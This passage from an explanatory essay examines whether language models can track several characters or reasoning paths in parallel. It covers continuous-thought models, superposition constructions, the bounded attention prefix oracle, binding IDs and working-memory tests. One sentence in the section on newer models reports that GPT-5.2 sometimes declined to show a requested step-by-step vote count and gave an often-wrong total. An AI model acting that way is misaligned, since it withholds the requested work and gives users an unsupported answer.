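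To see what the thoughts contained, the researchers cut them short and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, the starting character belonged to four categories. After one thought, the model spread its probability over these categories, giving the most, 33%, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is reached through one of the other three. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which examines all points one step away, then all points two steps away, and so on.

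Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can do this. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

thought(c) = (1 / √|V(c)|) × Σ over v in V(c) of embedding(v)

where V(c) is the set of all points within c steps of the start, and |V(c)| is their number. The first layer copies the two endpoints of each edge onto a token that stands for the edge. In the second layer, the thought acts as a query that matches every edge starting at a point in the set, and attention adds the points where those edges end. The feed-forward part then removes weak noise and evens out the weights. A single pass therefore moves the whole search forward by one step. At the end, the model checks which of the two possible answers is in the vector.

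This requires as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between two connected points. If a transformer of fixed depth writes ordinary tokens instead, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for a graph of n points. For 100 points and a diameter of 6, that is 6 thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 tokens. Nobody has proved that a faster written method is impossible. The construction also gives every token its own direction, so the vector needs at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens.

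Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. It solved nearly all the puzzles, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. The two-layer model's thought vectors were closer to the embeddings of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones, and closest to those on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) and *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) study mathematically how training produces such vectors. So a transformer can represent several rival paths in one vector, and if ordinary models don't, the architecture alone can't be the reason.

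### Do the trained models search in parallel?

Hao and colleagues' own results already gave reason to doubt that Coconut's score on ProsQA depended on its continuous thoughts. They trained a version that replaced every continuous thought with the same pause token, a filler token that gives the model another position to compute on but carries no result forward. It scored 96.6%, almost as high as Coconut. A version trained in the same stages but without any thoughts scored 95.5%.

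Later teams altered or removed the thoughts directly. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) perturbed them and swapped them between questions, because changing a thought that matters should change the answer. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added noise much larger than the thoughts, and a Llama model trained with Coconut still solved 99.4% of ProsQA, exactly as it did without the noise. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four fine-tuned models, which had learned ordinary text before their Coconut training, accuracy fell by at most one point. The final answer dominated these models' predictions from the first step, so they had apparently found it while processing the question.

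*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) attributes Coconut's advantage on such puzzles to its training data. The earlier comparison was with a model that had never seen the worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in words or reason in thoughts, using the same data for all three. On ProsQA, these models were exactly as accurate when they answered immediately as when they reasoned in Coconut's thoughts.

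The search-like pattern doesn't depend on feeding vectors back either. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found it just as clearly in a model that used pause tokens instead. They also ran models on one question while replacing internal vectors with those from another question. On the graph puzzles, swapping in vectors from the other question's prompt produced that question's answer, but swapping in vectors from the thoughts had almost no effect.

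Arithmetic is different. The table shows how accurate GPT-2 models trained with Coconut were with and without the thoughts.

| Model and task | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, ProsQA (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned, ProsQA (Aswal and colleagues) | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuned, school arithmetic (Aswal and colleagues) | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Two layers, trained from scratch, simplified ProsQA (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | 94.5% | 13.8% |

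The thoughts clearly matter in arithmetic, but they mostly form a single chain of steps. Where models needed their thoughts and answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode the expected step-by-step solution from them in 65 to 93% of cases. Aswal and colleagues rarely found two different intermediate results in one thought.

Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence that thoughts keep options open in arithmetic. They improved Coconut's training, let a GPT-2 model do the first steps in thoughts, and had it write the rest 100 times with random sampling. After one thought, the model produced about 19 different next steps on average, compared with about 4 after one written step. This number should keep growing in a true breadth-first search, but it rose only slightly and then fell to about 16 after five thoughts. The extra alternatives also didn't help the model choose the right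 answer. At least one of the 100 attempts was right for 82% of the problems after one thought and 62% after one written step, but the most frequent answer was right for about 44% in both cases.

Only the models trained from scratch both show several candidates in their thoughts and depend on those thoughts. Even for them, the drop to 13.8% without the thoughts overstates this dependence. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model must often have produced something else, which suggests that the unfamiliar format also lowered its accuracy. Width mattered more than depth, as we would expect from Zhu and colleagues' construction. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with 2 layers and vectors of 768 entries reached 96%, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 entries reached only 72%.

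The fine-tuned models may still search in parallel, even though their thoughts have little effect on their answers. They solve the puzzles, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open the possibility that the models do some kind of search while processing the prompt. Cui and colleagues suspect that the models rely on surface cues instead. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies the question in chess and argues that a model's weights matter more there than its latent scratchpad.

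### Rival continuations and a cast of characters

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that language models can't process several different lines of meaning in parallel, but their experiments test a narrower claim. They put two candidates for the same word into one position of a model that had never received such an input. A text has only one word in each place, so training on text favors settling on one. Settling on one word is little evidence of how many roles a model can follow across a text, since a person also settles on one reading of a smudged word and can still follow many characters in a novel.

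Mara, Tobias and Ines each have a paragraph of ordinary tokens at a different place in the context, so they don't compete for the same position. A forward pass that writes a line for Tobias can draw on all three paragraphs, and the soft-thinking experiments don't show a model losing any of them. A relevant experiment would use an ordinary prompt whose next token depends on several characters at once, such as the majority vote on the house. Studies of two calculations in one pass come closer to this.

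The Baidu result is also compatible with a model that weighs several roles within a single pass. A soft token exists only when the previous pass gave probability to more than one continuation. The failure occurs when the next pass receives that mixture as input.

This matters most for a role that is still undecided. The unsigned note on the kitchen table could be from Ines or Tobias. If the model's chain of thought reaches the words "The writer is" and the software feeds back a blend of the two names, the model will probably continue as if it had written the more likely name.

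## The view that attention can move only a little information at a time

A third view accepts that a transformer can process the paragraphs about Mara, Tobias and Ines in parallel, but holds that the bottleneck comes when attention has to combine the results at the position where the answer forms. Schnabel and colleagues classify problems by how much information about earlier text has to reach that position.

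This limit is different from the size of the context window. A model allowed to write any amount of text can, in principle, work through everything in the window.

### What a window can do in principle

Li and Wang state their theorem, which equates a fixed-size transformer's window with a Turing machine's memory, as an equation:

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

Here n is the length of the input, and s(n), which is at least n, is the number of tokens on the left and the number of memory cells on the right, up to a constant factor. The transformer's numerical precision and number of parameters are fixed.

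In one half of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens in a buffer, computing the forward pass, appending the new token and deleting the oldest. This takes memory proportional to the window's length, so the transformer can't solve any problem that needs more. Everything a model has to remember about all its characters must therefore fit in the window at once.

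The other half is the construction in which each pass reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the end. It uses the window as a queue, like a Post machine, a 1936 model of computation whose only memory is a queue. One layer and one attention head are enough. The positional encoding gives the oldest token in the window the highest attention score, so the head copies that token's symbol to the newest position, which already contains the machine's state. The feed-forward part then applies the rule.

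A queue is slow because the machine can reach only the symbol at the front. To get back to a cell it has just left, it has to send all the others through the window. With s cells, this takes about s tokens, so a program that runs for t steps takes about t × s tokens.

Suppose a process uses 1,000 cells and runs for 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, it costs 10⁷ tokens by itself, and ten such processes in ten separate windows cost 10⁸. If they take turns in a single window, the window has to hold 10,000 cells, and there are 100,000 steps in total:

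10,000 cells × 100,000 steps = 10⁹ tokens

Ten processes sharing one window send ten times as much memory through the queue as they would in separate windows, because each step of one process also sends the memory of the other nine.

This penalty depends on the schedule. Each time the whole queue passes through the window, a program can advance all ten processes by one step if it stores each process's state next to that process's memory. It then needs 10,000 rounds of 10,000 tokens, or 10⁸ tokens in total, the same as ten separate runs. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, mention the standard result behind this, which is that a one-queue machine can simulate a machine with several memory tapes in about t × s steps.

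Their main result, from December 2025, is a construction that needs fewer tokens. It replaces the single queue with many queues of increasing length and keeps recently used memory in the short ones, so the machine rarely searches the long ones. Each attention head reads one queue. A step then takes about s^c tokens instead of s, and c shrinks as the network gets more heads. For a program with one tape, c is 6 divided by the total number of heads in all layers. With 24 heads, c is 1/4, so a step in 10,000 cells takes about 10 tokens instead of 10,000. The ten processes that take turns would need about 10⁶ tokens.

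However, this figure leaves out large constants. Every token in the construction records one symbol from each queue, so 24 queues of zeros and ones already require 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, different tokens, compared with the 262,144 in Gemma 4's vocabulary.

Li and Wang also list older constructions that need only about one token per step. These need a window that holds the full record of the computation, and numerical precision that grows with the computation's length. In one, by Merrill and Sabharwal, the model writes down only what has changed and looks up the latest entry for a cell when it needs it. The ten processes would take about 100,000 tokens, which fits easily into a window of a million tokens.

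In all these constructions, the researchers set the weights by hand, and the model writes out every intermediate symbol. The constructions therefore don't show how much a trained model can combine in one forward pass, which is what the third view is about.

### The bounded attention prefix oracle

Schnabel and colleagues represent the bottleneck with a simplified model called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). They split the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix and limit what information can pass between them.

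The prefix can send a summary of at most a bits. The summary can't depend on the suffix, just as the residual stream of an early token has no access to later ones. In addition, attention can fetch up to b tokens from the prefix. It can use the suffix to choose them, but it has to score each prefix token separately. The answer is then

answer = h(summary, fetched tokens, suffix, position of the cut)

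where h can be any function at all. A BAPO solves a problem if the answer is right for every input and every possible cut. If attention selects more than b tokens, the answer has to be right whichever b of them arrive.

A problem counts as easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and as hard if they have to grow with the input. If the effective bandwidth of real models is a small constant, as Schnabel and colleagues conjecture, the models should fail on hard problems once the input is long enough.

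| Problem | What is known to be enough | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item at a given position in a list | 1 token | Easy |
| Check whether two lists are identical | 1 bit and 1 token | Easy |
| Check whether any number in a list adds up to zero with the last one | 1 token | Easy |
| Follow a process with q possible states | log₂ q bits, rounded up | Easy for any fixed q |
| Decide whether most of n votes are yes | log₂ n bits, rounded up | Hard |
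| Check whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero with the last one | The whole prefix | Hard |
| Check whether a path leads from one point of a network to another | The whole prefix | Hard |

Comparing two lists of n bits would take an n-bit message without attention, but with attention one fetched token is enough, because a single mismatch proves that the lists differ. (The extra bit reports mismatches entirely within the prefix.) The same applies to any question that one or two passages can settle, such as which sibling has found a later will.

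No single token determines the result of a close vote, so the summary has to include a count, which needs more bits as the number of voters grows. Schnabel and colleagues prove that fetching more tokens hardly helps unless attention can fetch nearly all of them.

The path problem also comes up in stories. Suppose a family saga mentions hundreds of conversations about a will, and the prompt ends with the question of whether the news could have reached Ines from the lawyer. If everyone passes on what they hear and the order of the conversations doesn't matter, the model has to work out whether a path of conversations connects the lawyer to Ines.

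### Why paths are hard

An example with ten rumours illustrates the proof's idea. Each rumour starts with a different person and spreads in rounds. In every round, each person who knows a rumour passes it on to one new person, and no two of them choose the same listener. The prefix lists all the conversations. The suffix names one of the ten people at the start and one of the ten at the end, and the task is to determine whether the first person's rumour reached the second.

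Suppose attention can fetch three conversations for each of the 100 possible questions. It can search for the two names in the question, but a conversation in the middle of the story contains neither name, and attention has to score it without following the chain it belongs to. The proof takes all the conversations that attention would fetch across the 100 questions, at most 300 in total, and keeps them the same in every version of the story. If the story has 301 rounds, at least one round contains none of these conversations, so its ten listeners can swap places freely.

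This gives 10!, or 3,628,800, versions of the story. A 21-bit summary has only 2,097,152 possible values, so at least two versions must produce the same summary. At least one rumour ends with a different person in each. If the question in the suffix is about that rumour, the right answer is yes for one version and no for the other. But the BAPO receives the same summary, fetched conversations and suffix for both, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

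As the number of people and conversations grows, the BAPO needs more bits or more fetched tokens. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the true requirement is higher than the one they prove.

### How many bits a cast of characters needs

The row about processes in the table applies directly to roles. Suppose Tobias's role has 16 states: four levels of trust in Mara, combined with whether he knows about the later will and whether the others know about his job loss (4 × 2 × 2). A summary of 4 bits can then carry his state across any cut. Ten independent roles of this kind have 16¹⁰ joint states, and the summary needs

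log₂(16¹⁰) = 10 × 4 = 40 bits

Formally, ten roles are as easy as one, because the 40 bits they need are also a constant. But if a model's effective bandwidth is fixed, the summary will no longer fit once there are enough roles. If the model relies on such a summary, it is limited by the number of roles and the size of their states, and a longer story with the same cast needs no more bits.

Forty bits is an upper bound, and often a loose one. If the text includes a statement that Tobias no longer trusts Mara at all, and the last line is a question about his trust in her, attention can retrieve that statement without retrieving anything about the other nine roles. A summary is more useful when no single passage answers the question, for example when forty small remarks have each raised or lowered his trust by one level.

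Even then, a real transformer might compute Tobias's current state in the residual stream at his latest appearance, and attention at the end could fetch only that result. The BAPO can't do this because its attention can fetch only the original tokens, so every computed state has to go into the summary, which can't depend on the question. A transformer would need to move something like the full 40 bits only if the answer depended on the exact state of all ten roles in a way it couldn't work out beforehand.

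### Tests on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. For each task, the researchers generated 100 random instances at each of four input sizes, from 6 to 200. They designed the instances so that shortcuts wouldn't help. In the voting task, for example, the winning side won by only one vote. In the path task, the network was two separate paths, and the two points were either on the same path or on different ones.

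Most models did well on the main easy problems at every input length. On the three hard problems, accuracy dropped as inputs got longer, and at length 200 even the larger models did no better than guessing. With 100 yes-or-no questions, guessing usually produces a score between 40% and 60%, so the test could have missed a small remaining ability.

The researchers then tried two tasks closer to ordinary use. In the first, the models read a collection of hotel reviews, each with either one or five stars. They were much better at finding the only negative review (a lookup) than at deciding whether most reviews were positive (a vote). The researchers had checked that a small model could classify each review, so the models probably had trouble combining the reviews. In the second task, short Python programs passed the letters "a" and "b" along two chains of variables, and the models had to name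 the letter in one variable at the end. Accuracy on this path problem was also much lower than in the search for the negative review.

These results fit the conjecture, but the experiments measured accuracy, not how many bits attention moved. A model might also fail at long paths because it has too few layers to follow them. Too few layers wouldn't explain failure on the vote, which a very shallow circuit can decide. But the vote is also hard to explain by limited bandwidth, because a count of 200 votes takes only 8 bits and a typical attention head delivers a vector of 128 numbers. If bandwidth is the problem, trained models use only a tiny part of what the architecture provides.

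Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what causes the low bandwidth. They suggest it may even be useful, because a model that ignores most details of its input could generalise better to new text. They also cite evidence that attention tends to learn dependencies among only a few tokens, and that a single token's influence fades as the input grows.

Transformers can also fail at problems that need little bandwidth. A BAPO has to pass on only one bit to find out whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, but Hahn and Rofin, whom Schnabel and colleagues cite, showed that transformers have trouble learning a solution that works at new lengths. Tracking which side a character is on poses the same problem if the character changes sides with every betrayal. The models also did poorly on one of the easy problems in the tests, checking whether two sets overlap when each is written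 as a string of zeros and ones. Schnabel and colleagues attribute this to the models' imprecise handling of positions.

### Where the BAPO is unrealistic

The BAPO is more powerful than a transformer in some ways, because it can do unlimited computation on each side of the cut and always has exact positions. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since even unlimited computation can't replace missing information. But a real network may still fail on a problem that is easy for the BAPO, because it may be unable to compute the required summary.

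In other ways, the BAPO is weaker than a transformer. It has one round of attention instead of one per layer, and its attention can't fetch computed results. Schnabel and colleagues showed that the three hard problems stay hard if attention has graded scores and any fixed number of rounds. They argue that unlimited computation on the suffix makes up for not being able to fetch computed results, but this is doubtful for some inputs. A network with enough layers could trace all ten rumours while it processes the story and store each rumour's origin at that rumour's last conversation. A single fetch would then answer the question. The proof rules this out only because the BAPO can't fetch that stored result.

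Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, found a more serious flaw. If the input appears twice in a row, a BAPO can solve any problem with a one-bit summary. Wherever the cut falls, either the prefix or the suffix contains a complete copy of the input, and that side can find the answer because its computation is unlimited. A BAPO that may write intermediate steps could therefore copy the input first and then solve any yes-or-no problem, even one that no computer can solve.

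The repair requires the BAPO to build its summary under the same limits that apply to its answers. It must compute the summary of a longer prefix from the summary of a shorter one, a few fetched tokens and the text in between. A second copy of the input then no longer helps. All the problems in the table stay in the same class, and the calculation for ten roles still holds because a role's new state follows from its old state and the latest events.

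### Why writing the state down helps

Writing out intermediate steps turns a hard problem into many easy ones. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and 3 fetched tokens can carry out any computation that always ends with a yes-or-no answer, if it can write as much as it needs. The BAPO simulates a Turing machine by writing out the machine's entire memory after every step, with a marker for the machine's state next to the cell being read. Each step changes very little, so almost every new symbol is a copy of the corresponding symbol in the previous version. To write each new symbol, the BAPO fetches the corresponding symbol, the one before it, and the marker. The 2-bit summary supplies the content of the cell next to the marker.

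The same method works for the ten roles. Suppose the model ends every scene with a line giving each character's current state. To update the line for Tobias, it needs only his previous line and whatever the scene has changed for him, which is 4 bits and an event instead of 40 bits. With more roles, the model has to write more lines, but attention doesn't have to move more information for each line. A question about the whole cast also becomes manageable, because the model can go through the lines one by one and keep a running total.

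Copying the whole memory after every step makes the output long, at about t × s tokens, as with a single queue. The theorem shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and a model might not use it. When Schnabel and colleagues let the same six models think step by step in fewer than 250 words, accuracy on the hard problems improved modestly on short inputs but still dropped on long ones. The reasoning model o3 did extremely well without a word limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well. They often used thousands of reasoning tokens per question, and sometimes more than 10,000.

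### Newer models and the number of written steps

Tomlinson and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the weakness was not limited to the models of 2024. They used the three hard problems, with input sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 instances per size. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. So did Gemini's with the smallest reasoning budget it allows, 128 tokens. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on all three problems, even at the lowest setting. The leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, are newer and may be able to handle longer inputs without reasoning.

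GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini used far more, between 8,000 and 9,000 for 101 votes, but got only about 75% of the longer votes right. On two easy problems, finding the largest number in a list and comparing two lists, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect without reasoning. With reasoning, its token use on these problems levelled off as the inputs grew.

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove how many written tokens a BAPO with constant bandwidth needs. The table gives the order of magnitude, and the upper limits assume the repaired model.

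| Problem | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n votes | n | n × log n |
| Two of n numbers that add up to zero with the last one | n | n |
| Path in a network with n points and m connections | m | n² |
| Follow a chain of k pointers, each giving the position of the next | not proved | k |

The proof of the lower limits extends the argument about the rumours. If the BAPO writes far fewer tokens than the input contains, there are two inputs with different answers for which attention fetches the same information at every written step. The BAPO then writes the same chain of thought and gives the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong.

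With a large cast, how much the model must write therefore depends more on the kind of question than on the number of characters. Suppose each of 1,000 villagers has exactly one confidant. To work out who hears a secret after it has passed through five people, the model can write down five names in order and ignore everyone else. But it has to write on the order of 1,000 tokens to determine whether most of the village supports the mayor.

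The researchers tested the lower limits on reasoning length by turning off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and telling it to solve the problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words before answering. On the number and path problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on inputs of size 101. GPT-5.2's internal reasoning had used more tokens than that, so much of it was unnecessary. However, 200 words should fail on long enough inputs, because the minimum amount of reasoning needed grows with the input.

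GPT-5.2 did badly on the voting task in this format. Tomlinson and colleagues told it to count the votes one at a time, and it sometimes kept a correct running tally. Other times it declined to show a step-by-step count or immediately wrote a total, which was often wrong. With its internal reasoning on, the same model solved the task almost perfectly, so it could evidently count. A prompt for a running record of ten characters can fail in the same way if the model writes only the final result.

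## Whether each role has its own internal state

If the text contains a written record of ten characters' states, the model can use attention to retrieve them. Without such a record, its activations may still contain something like a separate representation of each character, or only scattered facts that the model combines when a character speaks. A role could also have state that appears nowhere in the text, such as a suspicion or a secret. Researchers have looked for both separate representations and unwritten state, mostly using small artificial processes, very short stories and guessing games.

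### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on data from five hidden processes that ran side by side. At every step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers merged the five symbols into a single token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens, or 433 with a start marker. Nothing in the data indicated that each of the 432 tokens combined five symbols.

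To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the state of every process. Three of the processes have three hidden states each. An estimate for one of these processes consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two numbers are enough to specify it. The other two processes are more unusual, but the state of each also takes two numbers.

The model could use a factored representation, which keeps each independent process in its own set of directions. It could also use a joint representation, which has roughly one number for every combination of states:

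factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

If the roles are independent, the factored representation loses no information. With many roles, it is also the only one of the two that fits in a residual stream, which has a few thousand dimensions. Ten independent roles with 16 states each need 10 × 15 = 150 dimensions in factored form and 16¹⁰ − 1, or about 1.1 trillion, in joint form.

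Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the model's activations. A factored model should need 10 and a joint one 135. In their main model, which had 4 layers and vectors of 120 entries, the count fell from about 100 before training to 11. Vectors of 120 entries can't hold a full joint representation, but models with 480 entries gave similar results, so a lack of room doesn't explain the preference for a factored one.

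The researchers also varied the symbols of each process while holding the other four fixed, to find the directions that belonged to it. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the sets together spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The model had learned to split the tokens into their parts in the embedding, before the first layer.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can keep several processes apart at a single position, and that ordinary next-token training can lead it to do so. However, every token in the experiment carried information about all five processes, while in a story usually one character acts at a time. The main experiment used sequences of only 8 tokens, although the results were similar with 33 and 101. Shai and colleagues tested only small models, but they consider it plausible that larger ones also factor their representations.

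### When the processes depend on each other

Mara, Tobias and Ines are not independent, because what one of them does changes what the others know and want. However, a model can still represent some dependent processes separately. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it, and the model still learned a factored representation. The token contained all the symbols, so the model could use it to update its estimate for each process separately. Similarly, if the text states that Ines tells Tobias about the later will, the model can update Tobias's state from that sentence without a joint estimate for the two siblings.

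Tracking each character separately gets harder when the text links two characters but leaves the facts open. Suppose a letter disappears from the kitchen, and exactly one of Mara and Ines took it, with equal probability. A factored representation, which keeps a separate estimate for each character, gives each a 50% chance of being the thief. Multiplying the estimates gives a 25% chance that both took it and a 25% chance that neither did, although both outcomes are impossible. If the text then reveals that Ines was away all day, the probability for Mara should rise to 100%. In the factored version it stays at 50%, because nothing connects the two estimates.

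Shai and colleagues created this kind of link with noise. With probability ε, they replaced a token with a random one, and the model could not tell which tokens were genuine. A token that is very unlikely given the estimate for the first process is probably noise, so it also carries little information about the second process. The estimates therefore become correlated, and a factored representation makes worse predictions than a joint one.

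The models factored anyway, at least at first. At every noise level, their representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With ε = 0.2, they stayed near 10. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and the models recovered some of the lost accuracy. So a small transformer can learn how two processes are connected, but it first represents them as separate and needs further training to correct this.

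When Ines's alibi comes up, a language model can also handle the missing letter by attending back to the sentence stating that one of the two sisters took it. The model then doesn't need to carry the connection in its estimates of the sisters. Shai and colleagues didn't test this, since their tokens never described the processes in words.

### How facts stay attached to the right character

In a story, facts about different characters stand at different places in the text, so they don't have to share one vector. The model needs some way of marking which fact belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with pairs of statements, such as that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for each name and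 each country:

activation for the k-th name = vector for the name + name tag k

activation for the k-th country = vector for the country + country tag k

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by switching the two countries' tags and changing nothing else. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second, because the model gave each person the other's city. When they switched the tags of both the names and the countries, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect on accuracy.

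These results show that the tags control the answers and that a character doesn't need its own set of directions. All the tags lie in the same small part of the activation space, and the closer two tags are, the less well the model tells them apart. That could become a problem with many characters, but these tests used only two people.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of linked items, nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten kinds of text. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model looked up its answer. The new answer depends on what those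 activations contain:

| Information in the copied activations | New answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the right group (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |

All three kinds of information were present. Position alone was enough when the group was at the beginning or end of the list, but in the middle of a list of 20 it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The positional signal was less precise there, and the model often picked a neighbouring group. The name and the direct pointer stayed precise and made up for much of this.

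Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the process for Gemma-2-2B in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = a × bell curve around position p + b × [i = n] + c × [i = r]

Here p is the group that the position signal indicates, n is the group that contains the name from the question, and r is the group that the direct pointer indicates. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The bell curve is wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends, and b and c also vary along the list. The similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability.

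The position signal for the middle groups weakened gradually as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, so there is no clear maximum number of characters. A weak position signal does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, because all three signals indicate the same group in an ordinary prompt, and the model consistently answered correctly when the researchers made two of them agree. The experiments therefore show which part of the mechanism weakens first, but not how often a model confuses characters when its signals are left unaltered.

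The distance between groups also matters. When the researchers added a total of 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the position signal in Gemma-2-2B nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name signal weakened. A story looks more like this padded list than the compact one, because two mentions of Tobias can be pages apart.

### Beliefs put together on demand

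Characters can also be wrong about the facts. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked what one character believed a container held. If neither character could see what the other was doing, the right answer about the other's container was "unknown".

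The main model was Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In its middle layers, the activations for each drink carried information about which character and container the drink belonged to. When the model processed the question, it used this information to compute whether the answer was the first or second drink in the story, then retrieved the word for that drink.

The researchers demonstrated the two steps by copying activations at the last token from a story with other drinks in a different order. The right answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the other one. When they copied activations from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because those activations already contained the word itself. When they copied layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong in both stories. Those activations indicated only that the answer was the first drink, which was beer in the original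 story.

The model used a further step when the story stated that Bob could see what Carla was doing. Before about layer 31, this information affected the answer only through the sentence that contained it. From that layer on, it was in the activations for the question and answer. The model apparently works out what Bob knows about Carla's actions when it processes the question, rather than updating a list of Bob's beliefs as the story goes along.

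Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model is better off labelling the facts for later retrieval, because it can't foresee the questions. This supports part of the single-thread view, since a character's point of view can come together only when the text calls for it. But the labels for both characters are there all along, as we would expect if a model carries many roles at once.

The analysis used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, each with two characters and two objects. It explains how the model succeeds in simple cases but can't show where the method fails. To follow a scene in which Mara suspects that Tobias knows what Ines found, the model would need several such steps, each in a higher layer than the last.

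### Where in the network personas differ

The tags concern what a character knows or has done, but a role also has a manner and a set of values, which the network may represent elsewhere. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave them statements that did or didn't fit 14 personas, such as a liberal, a utilitarian or an extravert, and recorded the activations at the last token of each statement. The differences were large only in the final third of the 32 layers.

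The personas overlapped. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the ethical personas shared 17.6% of the vector's entries examined for distinctive activity, while only 2.1% to 5.5% were unique to each political persona. A role like "conservative" would then be a pattern in a space that all roles use, rather than a separate compartment.

However, the models only processed these statements and did not play the personas. Sentences for and against same-sex marriage differ in content, whoever is speaking. The experiment also used only one persona per statement, so it doesn't show what happens to Tobias's manner while Mara is talking.

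### Numbers and objects that nobody wrote down

The evidence so far concerns facts that the text contains or implies. A human player in a guessing game can also keep a secret that no one else could work out. In the game of 20 questions described by Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot could name a different object each time the user regenerated its last reply, which suggests that it had never stored a choice.

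Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into three tests in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* and ran them on 17 models. In the simplest test, a user asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and a prepared reply said that it had. In 200 separate runs, the researchers then asked whether the number was 1, and they did the same for each number from 2 to 10. If there is one secret number and the answers are honest, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1.

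Seven of the 17 models never output "yes" for any number. The "yes" rates for the ten numbers added up to 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, but a total near 1 doesn't prove that a model had stored a number. A model that outputs "yes" 10% of the time for every number also reaches 1. Because the opening text was the same in every run, a model that had stored a number should output "yes" almost every time for that number and never for the other nine.

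GPT-4o's results for other ranges make a stored number very unlikely. For numbers from 1 to 3, the total was 2.18, so it said yes about 73% of the time, averaged over the three numbers. For numbers from 1 to 20, the total was 0.08. The model seems to have answered each question according to how plausible a yes would be. When models said yes, the number was often 7, which is also a common choice among people.

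The totals of zero are harder to interpret because a model could have a number in its activations and still deny it every time. This test uses only the model's answers, so it can't detect that.

The second test was a version of 20 questions with up to 250 comparisons, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o in 173. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the models not having an object in memory. But when they stated the object in every question, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games. Most of the failures must therefore have another cause, such as inconsistent judgements of weight or hardness, so the test is weak evidence about unwritten state.

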